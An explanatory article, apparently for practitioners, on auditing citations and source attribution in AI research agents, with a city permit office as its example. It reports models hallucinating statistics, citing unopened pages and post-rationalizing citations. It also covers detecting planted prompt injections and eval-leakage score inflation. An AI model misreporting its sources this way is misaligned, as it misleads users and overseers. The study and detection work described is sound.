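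In October 2026 they published results for seven systems, some of them recent. On one set of 65 research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The scoring may be strict because one model had instructions to look for objections, but it was equally strict for every system.

Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues think that citing unopened pages contributes to smoothing, but it can't be the main reason the other systems smoothed more, because Luna was one of the two that smoothed least. Citing unopened pages is still bad practice, since a search result's summary may leave out a condition such as "except on corner lots".

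### Finding where an error began

A research agent is often a chain of language models, each with its own task. In a typical chain, a *searcher* condenses web pages, a *researcher* turns the results into notes, and an *orchestrator* writes the final report. An unsupported sentence in the report could come from any of them.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for finding which agent introduced an error. The method starts with an unsupported sentence in the final report and compares it with what the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator did not introduce the error, the method finds the text that the orchestrator relied on, moves back to the agent that wrote it, and repeats the test. The search ends when it finds where the error was introduced or reaches an original web page.

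Suppose the permit office's orchestrator receives three notes. One gives the $85 fee and cites the fee schedule, one explains that corner lots need a site plan and cites the zoning guide, and one gives a waiting time of ten days with no citation. The method distinguishes four errors:

- *Hallucination:* the orchestrator writes that the fee is refundable, which is in none of the notes.
- *Uncited input reliance:* it writes that permits take ten days, using the note without a citation.
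- *Uncited output:* it gives the $85 fee but drops the citation.
- *Insufficient citations:* it writes that a corner-lot fence costs $85 and needs a site plan, but cites only the fee schedule.

Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For AI-Q, they also sampled sentences from each agent, whether or not those sentences reached the report.

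| Part of AI-Q | Sampled output with a mistake | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | None reported |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, yet 84.7% of the final errors were attributed to the orchestrator. This is partly because much of the researcher's output never reached the report. The method also traces each error back from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if both agents mishandled a sentence, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator. Fixing the orchestrator would therefore not necessarily remove 84.7% of the errors.

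About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were lost or incomplete citations, which a developer can fix without improving the model's knowledge. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a source. More seriously, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model and often attached an invented statistic to a real page.

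The researchers tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from single pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. Citation recall rose from about 65% to 70% with each change, and precision rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction. The standard errors for recall were 3 to 4 points, so the five-point gains could be chance, though the instruction takes almost no effort to try. A question-by-question comparison would show more reliably whether recall improved.

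When people classified 50 sentences from AI-Q, the tracing method assigned the same category to 76% of them. That is accurate enough to show a developer where to look first, but someone should read a few of the traced errors before rebuilding anything.

### Testing the support checker

All of these studies use a language model to judge whether a source text supports a claim. *Dr.Credit* (2026), for instance, prompts the model to split a claim into separate facts, look for each one in the supplied text, and use no outside knowledge. If the claim is that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, a page that mentions only the 2024 launch supports half of it.

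Researchers test a checker the same way they test a grader, by comparing its verdicts with people's. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the sensitivity and specificity of five checkers on 208 scientific claims that people had already marked.

| Checker | Unsupported claims flagged (specificity) | Supported claims passed (sensitivity) |
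|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 25% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% |
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 90% |

They then ran all five checkers on the same set of answers from research agents. The share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. A company could therefore cut its reported share of unsupported citations to about a sixth by switching from the strictest checker to the most lenient.

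The two results also show that a checker's error rates don't carry over from one kind of text to another. Four of the five checkers wrongly failed at least half of the supported scientific claims. At that rate they should have flagged at least half of the agents' citations, but none flagged more than about 18%. The agents' claims must have been much easier to match to their sources. To correct its citation scores, an office therefore needs error rates measured on a calibration sample of its own citations rather than taken from a public test.

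The checkers also disagreed about which citations to flag. If two of them each flagged 100 citations, only about 27 to 30 would be the same. Goo and colleagues respond with a rule that limits how many unsupported citations slip through. Staff collect *n* citations that people have judged unsupported and sort them by the checker's score, lowest first. To catch a share 1 − *α* of such citations, they find the score at position

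*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up, and flag every new citation at or below that score. With 99 unsupported examples and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

To meet the guarantee, a weak checker will also flag many good citations, which people then have to read. If one citation in ten is unsupported, the office must mark about 990 citations to find 99 bad ones. The guarantee also fails if new errors are subtler than those in the sample, so staff should draw the sample from the assistant's own answers. Before flagging a citation, the checker should try the other pages cited in the answer, because *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that those pages supported a substantial fraction of claims.

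### Claims on which people disagree

Sometimes a checker and a person disagree because the question has no clear answer. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, assembled 1,749 pairs of claims and documents from 14 public tests of checkers. They ran four language models on the pairs and picked out those where a model disagreed with the official label and three model judges all approved the model's reasoning. People reviewed these 344 pairs and found that the official label was wrong in 117, the case was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68.

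The most common kind of ambiguity was contextual (38%), as when a document gives only a surname and the claim gives a full name. Another 30% involved words with more than one reasonable reading, and 20% depended on outside knowledge. For example, one document mentioned "United" and the claim mentioned the "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United, so only a reader who knew the nickname would see support. Most of the rest concerned rounding, such as 1,000 for 1,000.3.

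Fixing the labels and removing the ambiguous pairs changed the ranking of the checkers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this job, fell from second place to fifth out of nine. It did especially badly when a claim required several steps of reasoning. On one set of such claims, it scored 59 out of 100, compared with 75 for OpenAI's o1.

Two strong models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85% of the clear pairs and 69% of the ambiguous ones. Some of that difference comes from how the pairs were selected, since a pair could be classed as ambiguous only if a model had disagreed with its label. But the reviewers also found the ambiguous pairs hard, and at first they agreed on only about half of the pairs they read.

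More capable models won't remove this problem, because the office still has to tell the checker how strict to be. Staff should write rules for common cases. For example, "two weeks" might count as support for "ten working days", while "about $85" might not support "$85". They could also add a third verdict, "unclear", and send claims with that verdict to a person. Seo and colleagues found that nine worked examples in the prompt improved almost every model they tried, so past decisions on unclear cases are worth saving as examples.

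Checkers also need claims that make sense on their own. Seo and colleagues discarded about 42% of their original material because nobody could verify statements such as "This is not considered overpopulation" as written. If an answer contains "It also applies to sheds", the checker should receive "The $85 fee also applies to sheds."

### When the supporting page is wrong

A citation can pass all four checks and still mislead. For example, a link to the city's old fence page, with its $60 fee, would pass. Most support checkers can't catch this because they test only whether the text entails the claim, and the *Dr.Credit* prompt explicitly excludes the authority of the source. That is a sensible way to measure support, but somebody has to judge the source separately. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026) found no public test that covers the whole chain from claim to citation,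 passage and reliability of the source.

Finding a second page that agrees helps only if that page got its information from somewhere else. Suppose a fence company, a neighbourhood association and a local newspaper all copied the $60 fee from the city's out-of-date page. An answer that cites all four pages appears well supported but has only one source. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a study of how misleading pages lead research agents to false conclusions, includes a prompt for checking a page's central claim by searching for its numbers, dates and named studies. The prompt favours accepting the claim if the search finds a real source that supports it, so a copy of the same mistake could be enough. Identical wording, shared errors and links back to the same page are signs of copying.

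What counts as a good source also depends on the question. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists study design, date, patient group and institutional authority as things to consider in a medical source. A sound trial in adults may be a poor basis for advice about a child. For a permit fee, the source's date and the authority that set the fee matter most.

For each citation, the checker should therefore record:

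- the claim, the exact passage, the verdict, and the name and version of the checker
- the page's address, the time the checker fetched it, and a saved copy, since the page may change later
- the publisher and the dates of publication and last update
- the period for which the fact holds, if the page gives one
- whether the page is the original source or repeats another, and which one.

Many pages lack some of this information, and the checker should record "unknown" instead of guessing. The fence page, for example, might have no date and no reference to the fee order. That would be a good reason to look for a better source before anyone relies on its $60 figure. Once staff have corrected the page, they can use the same records to find every stored answer that cited it.

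## Testing whether a source shaped the answer

A citation can pass every check that it supports the answer even if the cited page had no effect on that answer. Suppose the permit office's assistant says that a seven-foot fence needs a permit and cites the zoning guide, which sets the limit at six feet. The model may have taken the limit from the guide, or it may have learned from other cities' websites that six feet is a common limit, answered from memory, and then cited a passage that happened to agree. The resident would see the same text either way, and the office might notice the difference only when the city changed its limit and the assistant kept giving the old one.

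### Planting words to see whether the citation moves

A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that appears to match. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalization*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) The paper defines a citation as *faithful* if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement and helped to cause it. In one of its examples, a model that has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany cites a passage about nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

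They tested for this kind of word-matching. Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model, answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers copied a short phrase from a cited part of the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports no claim, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered passage.

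The model cited the passage in 57% of cases when it had previously judged the passage relevant but not cited it, in 55% when it had cited the passage for something else, and in 12% when the passage was chosen at random.

The paper's abstract presents the highest figure as the share of citations that are unfaithful, but the experiment measured how often the model cited a passage after a phrase from its answer was added to the end. Ordinary passages rarely end this way, so the rate of unfaithful citations in normal use could be very different. The percentages also seem to leave out reruns in which the model no longer made the original statement. It repeated the statement in 63% to 70% of reruns, so 57% of those would be about 36% to 40% of all reruns.

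The experiment shows that Command R+ often chose its citations by matching words. A citation that moves doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the passage the model first cited was still in the context and may well have shaped the answer.

### The 2026 reproduction and its control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

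They also added a control. They ran each question with the same passages but without the planted words, and subtracted the second citation rate from the first. These are the results on Natural Questions, the set of questions that Wallat and colleagues had used:

| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 14.0% | 0% |
| Taken from another question | 10.8% | 0% |
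| Already cited for another sentence, counting any citation | 84% | 100% |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting only the tested claim | 13.0% | 0% |

The zero in the first row follows from the design, because removing the planted words restores the original context. At a temperature of zero, the model should then repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The same reasoning applies to the 57%, so the control gives no reason to doubt that the planted words caused those citations.

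The third row shows that a rate without a control can mislead. The model had already cited all of these passages, and planting words in them made it cite them less often. Wallat and colleagues say they counted only citations for the planted statement, as in the fourth row, so their 55% may be sound, but they published no control for it.

On the other three sets of questions, the rates for retrieved but uncited passages were 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9%. These are far below 57%, and the control can't explain the difference because it subtracts nothing from them. The two studies used different models, planted phrases and citation formats, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun. The lowest rate came from a set of web pages with longer answers, so the rate depends on the material as well as the model.

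Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may just have been following instructions, since they had instructed it to use only the passages and the altered passage did contain the planted words. That is a fair objection to calling the behaviour post-rationalization. The citation is still wrong, because "Heath Ledger plays the" does not show which part Ledger played.

The study also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two showed no detectable difference from the original model, and the third did 3.0 points worse on the web pages. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points, so rewarding correct answers had not made the citations much more faithful.

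Wallat and colleagues suggest another test that suits the permit office better. Changing the relevant fact in a cited document should change the answer or the model's evidence for it. Staff could change "six feet" to "five feet" throughout a test copy of the pages and ask about a five-and-a-half-foot fence. If the assistant still answers that no permit is needed, it isn't using the guide.

### Removing documents one at a time

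Ablation measures a document's effect by leaving it out. Suppose documents A and B both list the $85 fence fee, and the model gives the answer "$85" these probabilities:

| Documents in the context | Probability of "$85" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

To get these numbers, a program supplies the original answer and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn. The model doesn't write a new answer each time, so random sampling of tokens adds no noise.

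The simplest method, *leave-one-out*, removes one document and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. Removing A lowers it by 0.02, from 0.90 to 0.88, and removing B leaves it at 0.90. Both documents appear almost irrelevant, although together they raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.90.

The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, avoids this by adding the documents one at a time and averaging over every order:

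- If A comes first, it adds 0.80 and B then adds 0.
- If B comes first, it adds 0.78 and A then adds 0.02.

A's average is (0.80 + 0.02)/2 = 0.41, and B's is (0 + 0.78)/2 = 0.39. The two values add up to 0.80, the whole effect of the documents. For *n* documents, the value of document *i* is

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>R</sub> [|*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*R* with *i*) − *v*(*R*)],

where *R* runs over every set of the other documents, |*R*| is the number of documents in it, and *v* is the probability of the answer with that set as the context. Ten documents have 1,024 possible sets, so in practice programs try a random sample of orders.

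Both methods are right here. Leave-one-out predicts that deleting one of the documents will barely change the answer, while the Shapley value divides the credit for the answer between them. If the wrong fee of $60 were on two pages, an employee who looked only at leave-one-out scores might conclude that neither page caused the error, even though both need correcting.

### ContextCite step by step

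Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effect of every sentence in a long context from a small number of random ablations. The method has five steps:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make about 32 shortened copies of the context, dropping each sentence from each copy with a probability of one half.
3. For each copy, record the probability *p* of the original answer, or of one statement in it, and convert it to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Unlike a probability, this number, the *logit*, has no upper or lower limit, so a straight-line formula suits it better.
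4. Fit the formula *b* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>* to the logits, where *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it wasn't. The fitting method, called LASSO, adds a penalty proportional to Σ<sub>i</sub> |*w<sub>i</sub>*|, which sets most of the weights to zero.
5. Read each weight *w<sub>i</sub>* as that sentence's score.

Thirty-two copies can be enough for a context of 98 sentences, as in one of the paper's examples, because usually only a few sentences matter. In a test with Wikipedia articles, 95% of the statements had at most six sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

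Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, using two sets of questions and one set of news articles to summarise. With 32 copies, it matched or beat leave-one-out, similarity of meaning and two methods that use the model's internal values. One measure was how well the scores predicted the effects of new random ablations, with 1 meaning they ranked the effects in exactly the right order. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) later compared methods on the same three datasets, with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and reported values of 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite on this measure.

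ContextCite can also find a *prompt injection*, an instruction that someone has hidden in a document to control the model's answer. In the original tests, it gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

Testing an answer takes about 32 extra runs of the model, which can all happen at the same time. These runs cover every statement in the answer. This number is manageable for an employee investigating one complaint, but scoring the permit office's 400 weekly answers would take 12,800 runs.

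### Where adding up the effects fails

ContextCite assumes that each sentence adds a fixed amount to the logit, whatever else is in the context. Documents A and B break this assumption because either one alone is enough. A straight-line fit to the four probabilities, without the penalty, gives A a weight of 2.30 and B a weight of 2.09, so both get credit. But the fit predicts a probability of 0.24 with neither document and 0.96 with both, where the true values are 0.10 and 0.90.

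More copies of the same fact cause more trouble. If five sentences all give the $85 fee, a random ablation drops all five only once in 32 tries on average, and a set of 32 ablations has a 36% chance of never doing so. The answer would then survive every ablation, and the program could give all five sentences scores near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back a few ablations and checking that the scores predict them. This helps, but the held-back ablations could also miss the case in which all five are absent. Running the question once with no documents would show what happens in that case.

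Two other faults arise because sentences depend on each other. First, if the context contains "Sheds need a permit. They cost $40", dropping the first sentence changes what "they" means. Second, if the assistant answers "A fence permit costs $85. Two cost $170", the second sentence follows from the first. The first sentence stays in place during the ablation, so the test may not show that the $170 depends on the fee schedule. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this second fault by tracing influence through the text the model has already written as well as directly from the prompt.

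### When the model already has the information

A low score can also mean that the model would have given the same answer without the document. To study this, Trinh and colleagues trained three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents and compared scores for the same passages before and after. They tested four methods, including ContextCite, and scores fell after training for three of them. The order of the passages also changed a great deal. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

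Trinh and colleagues then used the scores to guess which passages came from the training documents and which were new to the model. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the scores alone were almost no help. The researchers had to devise their own rules for turning scores into guesses, and better rules might do somewhat better.

They regard the lower scores as a failure because the passage still contains the knowledge the answer needs. Under the definition of contribution used here, a low score is correct if the model would have made the claim anyway. But it would be a mistake to delete the page as irrelevant. The zoning guide might score near zero this year because the model already has the six-foot limit, yet be the only source of the right answer after the city changes that limit.

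### Faster methods for long contexts

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few passages that matter most instead of scoring them all. To find five passages among 200, it splits them into eight groups of 25 and estimates a Shapley value for each group. It keeps the best five groups, halves each, and repeats until every group is a single passage. It also averages only the largest effects, by default the top fifth, because a passage may matter only when a certain other passage is present.

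In both tests, each method had to find malicious texts planted in long contexts. The table gives each method's precision, which is the share of the passages it picked that were malicious, and its time per answer. In the first test, the same false instruction appeared in five places in a long document. In the second, the 50 retrieved passages included up to five false texts.

| Method | Repeated instruction | Time | False texts | Time |
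|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 2 s | 0.74 | 1 s |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 s | 0.24 | 33 s |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 411 s | 0.83 | 180 s |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 s | 0.89 | 144 s |
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4 s | 0.87 | 2 s |

Leave-one-out did badly for the same reason as in the example with A and B, since removing one copy of the instruction left four others. More surprisingly, giving the model one passage at a time (the last row) was almost as accurate as TracLLM and 70 to 100 times faster. It worked because each planted text could produce the wrong answer alone. It would fail if one city page put corner lots in Zone B and another set the Zone B fee at $120, because neither page alone leads to "$120 for a corner lot". An office should therefore try single passages first and use TracLLM only for answers that no single passage explains.

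Other methods use the model's *attention weights*, the numbers that control how much each earlier token affects the one the model is writing. A model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, in units called attention heads. Averaging the weights across all heads takes little compute but is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, it did nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini.

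*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses ablations to learn how much weight to give each attention head. Its method, AT2, performed about as well as fitting a new formula for every answer, and took less than half the time of one run of the model. Training takes about 64,000 runs, as many as using ContextCite on 2,000 answers. An office that traced all 400 weekly answers would make up for the training in five weeks, but it would have to train AT2 again when it changed models. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the highest attention weights in each passage over random subsets of the context. It reports finding malicious texts more accurately than TracLLM in about a tenth of the time.

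None of these shortcuts guarantees how close its scores are to the true effects. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) provides such a guarantee, with an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out effect to within a chosen error. Once the context passes a certain length, making it longer doesn't increase the number of runs. The proof assumes that the model's output changes smoothly as parts of the context fade out, and the experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters. Even with no error, the algorithm would still give A 0.02 and B zero, because those are their leave-one-out effects.

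### How one model decides to add a citation

Ablation treats the model as a closed box. Van Dort and Heuss (*How Do LLMs Cite?*, 2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to find what makes it write a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a supporting document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to write a full stop or "[", which begins a citation.

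Many parts of the model were involved. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single part could restore it. An important early step linked the name "Uganda" in the document with the same name in the question. The model's internal values at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that whether the model cites may depend partly on matching names, in a process separate from the one that produces the answer.

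This fits the planting experiments, in which citations followed copied words. But the unrelated documents were about other subjects, so matching names was enough to tell the two kinds of document apart. A document about Uganda's currency would have been a harder test of whether the model checks anything besides names. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not show that the two processes are separate.

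Strengthening the identified parts of the model by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on the simple questions. On questions that needed several documents, the same change raised the share of answers citing exactly the right ones from 0.1% to 2.4%, which is still far too low to be useful. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may cite differently.

### When the provider returns only text

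Most of these methods need the probability of a particular answer, and many commercial services don't return it. Staff can estimate it by asking the question repeatedly and counting. These are three patterns they might see if they asked about the fence fee 20 times in each condition, with the number of "$85" answers in each cell:

| All pages | Without the cited page | No pages | Likely explanation |
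|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 2 | The cited page shaped the answer |
| 18 | 18 | 2 | Another page also leads to it |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | The model can answer from memory |

For the runs with no pages, staff should remove any instruction to decline when the pages don't contain the answer, because that instruction would hide what the model remembers. Twenty runs are plenty to tell 90% from 10%. Telling 90% from 88% would take about 3,800 runs of each kind, but an effect that small would rarely matter.

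TracLLM has a version for such services that compares the wording of the new and original answers. It worked well in the paper's tests, but it can miss a changed fact when the wording stays nearly the same, as in "A fence permit costs $60" and "A fence permit costs $85." For short factual answers, comparing the fact itself is better.

Testers can also run ContextCite or an attention method on a model with downloadable weights, giving it the same pages and the original answer. AttnTrace suggests this for closed models such as GPT-5. Testing on a substitute model can probably find an injected instruction that would sway most models. It can't show what the original model remembers, because the two models were trained differently.

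A support check is enough for most of the permit office's answers, such as telling a resident the fee. Staff need to test contribution when they want to find the cause of a wrong answer, decide whether a page is safe to delete, or make sure the assistant will follow a change in the rules. They can test the worked examples in the prompt the same way, by removing them.

Wallat and colleagues argue that readers of legal and medical answers also need faithful citations, because the sources are hard to check. Knowing that the model used a document would help these readers, but the model could still have misread it, as New York City's chatbot may have done with the official information on tips.

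## Teaching the model with examples in the prompt

Suppose the permit office puts 20 worked questions and answers in every prompt. They show the model how to state a fee, when to mention an exception, and when to send a resident to the permit desk. Staff can change what the model learns from this in-context training set by editing a list, which might begin like this:

| Question | Answer | Source | Valid from |
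|---|---|---|---|
| How much is a fence permit? | $85 | Fee order | 1 July |
| Does a five-foot fence need a permit? | No, only fences over six feet do | Zoning guide | 12 March |
| Can you speed up my application? | Please call the permit desk | Written by staff | 3 May |

People outside the company that trained a model usually can't inspect its training data, but an auditor can read 20 examples in a prompt in a few minutes and check each one against its source. If the list of examples has a version number and the office stores that number with every answer, staff can later find out which examples the model received. Some systems pick the few examples most similar to each question from a larger pool, so they have to record which ones they picked.

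Finding $85 in the list doesn't prove that the assistant's answer of "$85" came only from there. The figure could also come from a retrieved page or from training. Staff can test whether the model takes facts from examples at all by adding an invented example to a test copy, such as a $37 permit for kite masts. If the assistant then quotes $37 for a kite mast, the figure almost certainly came from the example, but this wouldn't prove where it got the $85.

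### Keeping the examples out of the test

An office that has already written 400 reference answers will be tempted to use some of them as examples. *The Eval Set That Started Leaking Into Your Prompt*, a blog post for developers, describes how this can happen unintentionally. A team keeps its test questions in a spreadsheet, which is its only file of labelled answers. Someone then adds software that searches this spreadsheet for examples similar to each prompt. The test score rises for four quarters while users are no happier. The mistake is easy to make, but the post doesn't identify the team, so it is an illustration rather than evidence.

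Suppose 100 of the permit office's 400 test questions are also in its pool of examples. The assistant answers 98% of those correctly, because the answer is in front of it, and 80% of the other 300. The reported score is

0.25 × 98% + 0.75 × 80% = 84.5%.

If staff later add another 100 test questions to the pool, the score rises to 89%, even though the assistant is no better at questions whose answers it hasn't been given.

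Removing identical questions from the pool isn't enough, because an example that answers "What does a fence permit cost?" also gives away the answer to "How much will I pay to put up a fence?" Both lists record the source of each answer, so a program can look for facts that appear in both.

Whether 84.5% is misleading depends on what residents ask, because the model uses the examples to answer their questions too. If the pool covers a quarter of their questions, 84.5% is a fair estimate of how often they get a correct answer. If it covers only 5%, the right figure is 80.9%. The office should therefore report accuracy separately for covered and uncovered questions, and weight the two figures by how often residents ask each kind.

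### Scoring with and without the examples

Once the lists are separate, staff can run the test with the examples and again without them. A third run, using 20 examples about something unrelated, helps to separate what the model learns about facts from what it learns about style. The results might be:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Twenty about another city's library | 81% |
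| The office's own twenty | 84% |

Here five of the eight points come from including any well-written answers in the prompt, and the other three come from using the office's own examples. With only one answer to each of the 400 questions, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance, so staff should collect at least four answers to each question.

Finding out which examples matter takes more work. Removing each of the 20 in turn and rerunning the whole test would need 8,000 answers, and most of the effects would be too small to detect. Starting from a particular error works better. If the assistant quotes $60 for a fence, staff can remove every example that mentions fences or $60 and ask the question 20 times with and without them. They should also repeat the test with the examples in several random orders, because the order alone can change a model's answers.

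### Estimating each example's influence with DETAIL

*DETAIL* (2024) describes a much faster way to score examples. It treats the model as if, on reading the prompt, it fitted a small regression to the examples and used the result to answer the new question. Theorists have shown that simplified models can work this way, though researchers dispute whether full-sized ones do. The method has four steps:

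1. Run the model on the prompt. For each example, take the model's internal values just before the answer, from a layer about halfway through the model. Call this list of numbers *m*, and write the answer as a number *y*.
2. Find the weights *β* that make the sum of (*mβ* − *y*)² over the examples as small as possible, with a penalty *λ* on large weights. This is called ridge regression.
3. For each example, and for the new question with its correct answer, calculate *g* = *m*(*mβ* − *y*) + *λβ*, which measures how strongly it pulls on the weights.
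4. With *n* examples, calculate each one's influence on the question as *n* × *g*<sub>question</sub> × (*K* + *λI*)<sup>−1</sup> × *g*<sub>example</sub>. *K* is a table built from the products of the examples' internal values, and *I* is the identity matrix.

A positive result means the example helps the model answer correctly, and a negative result means the example hinders it. Using the example itself as the question gives its *self-influence*, which is high when the example doesn't fit with the others.

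Suppose four examples concern fence heights, and *m* is just the number of feet above six. Let *y* be 1 if the fence needs a permit and −1 if it doesn't. The last example is wrong. With a negligible penalty, the fitted weight is 0.2, and the scores are:

| Example | *m* | *y* | Self-influence | Influence on a question about a 7.5-foot fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight feet: permit needed | 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
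| Seven feet: permit needed | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Five feet: no permit | −1 | −1 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Four feet: permit needed (wrong) | −2 | 1 | 3.14 | −1.18 |

The wrong example stands out in both columns. Without it, the regression's value for the 7.5-foot fence rises from 0.3 to 1, the correct answer. In a real model, *m* has thousands of numbers instead of one. The researchers compress them to about 1,000, so the calculation takes only a few seconds.

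They tested DETAIL mainly on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with prompts of 20 examples. The model had to classify news articles, film reviews and other sentences. They replaced the category names with meaningless letters so that the model had to learn the categories from the examples. When they mislabelled four of the 20 examples, self-influence found the mislabelled ones much sooner than leave-one-out did, and took about a tenth of the time. Leave-one-out did little better than checking examples at random.

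They also removed the ten examples with the lowest influence and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing ten at random. They then repeated this with GPT-3.5, still using scores calculated on Vicuna because GPT-3.5's internal values are not public.

| Task | Vicuna, DETAIL | Vicuna, random | GPT-3.5, DETAIL | GPT-3.5, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 74.7% | 65.4% | 84.2% | 66.0% |
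| Film reviews (SST-2) | 60.7% | 46.9% | 81.2% | 61.8% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 55.5% | 45.7% | 69.0% | 42.0% |
| News topics | 41.2% | 37.9% | 51.5% | 44.7% |

The gains on GPT-3.5 are encouraging for offices that use a closed model, but some of the baselines are very low. Each film-review task has only two categories, so guessing would score 50%, and Vicuna scored lower than that after random removal. DETAIL's advantage could be smaller with a current model that learns such tasks easily.

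A mislabelled example did the most harm in the middle of the list and less at either end. Reordering the examples by self-influence raised Vicuna's accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 points. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2 to 3 points when three examples were mislabelled, but by almost nothing when all were correct. An office that has found a wrong example is therefore better off correcting it than moving it.

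DETAIL also requires answers that can be expressed as numbers. It would work for the permit office's yes/no questions, but not for explanations of how to appeal a refusal.

### How well models learn from supplied material

Ranking examples is useful only if the model can learn from what it is given. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents. The documents contain material that is unlikely to have been in models' training data, such as the laws of a fictional country, the rules of a new game or the manual for an invented drone system. Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes/no criteria for each task, and a model solves a task only if its response meets all of them.

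The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. *ContextGuard* (2026) notes that GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the supplied documents. Nearly all of its successes therefore depended on them.

The scores are low largely because a task counts as solved only if the response meets every criterion. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by one criterion each, and meeting those criteria would have raised its score to about 37%. Three quarters of these single misses involved a local rule about how to respond, such as writing an exact warning phrase when a number is missing from a log, so a response could fail even if its facts were right.

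Permit offices often face this problem. A resident asks about a fee, but only the instructions contain the rule that every answer about fees must include the date from which the fee applies. Zhong and colleagues estimate that a model could infer only 23% of such rules from the question, while 95.5% were traceable to the supplied material. They had GPT-5.1 list the relevant rules before answering, check its draft against the list, and fix any violations. This raised its score to 28.1%. Generic self-criticism with the same amount of computing did not improve the score, so the gain probably came from the list of rules.

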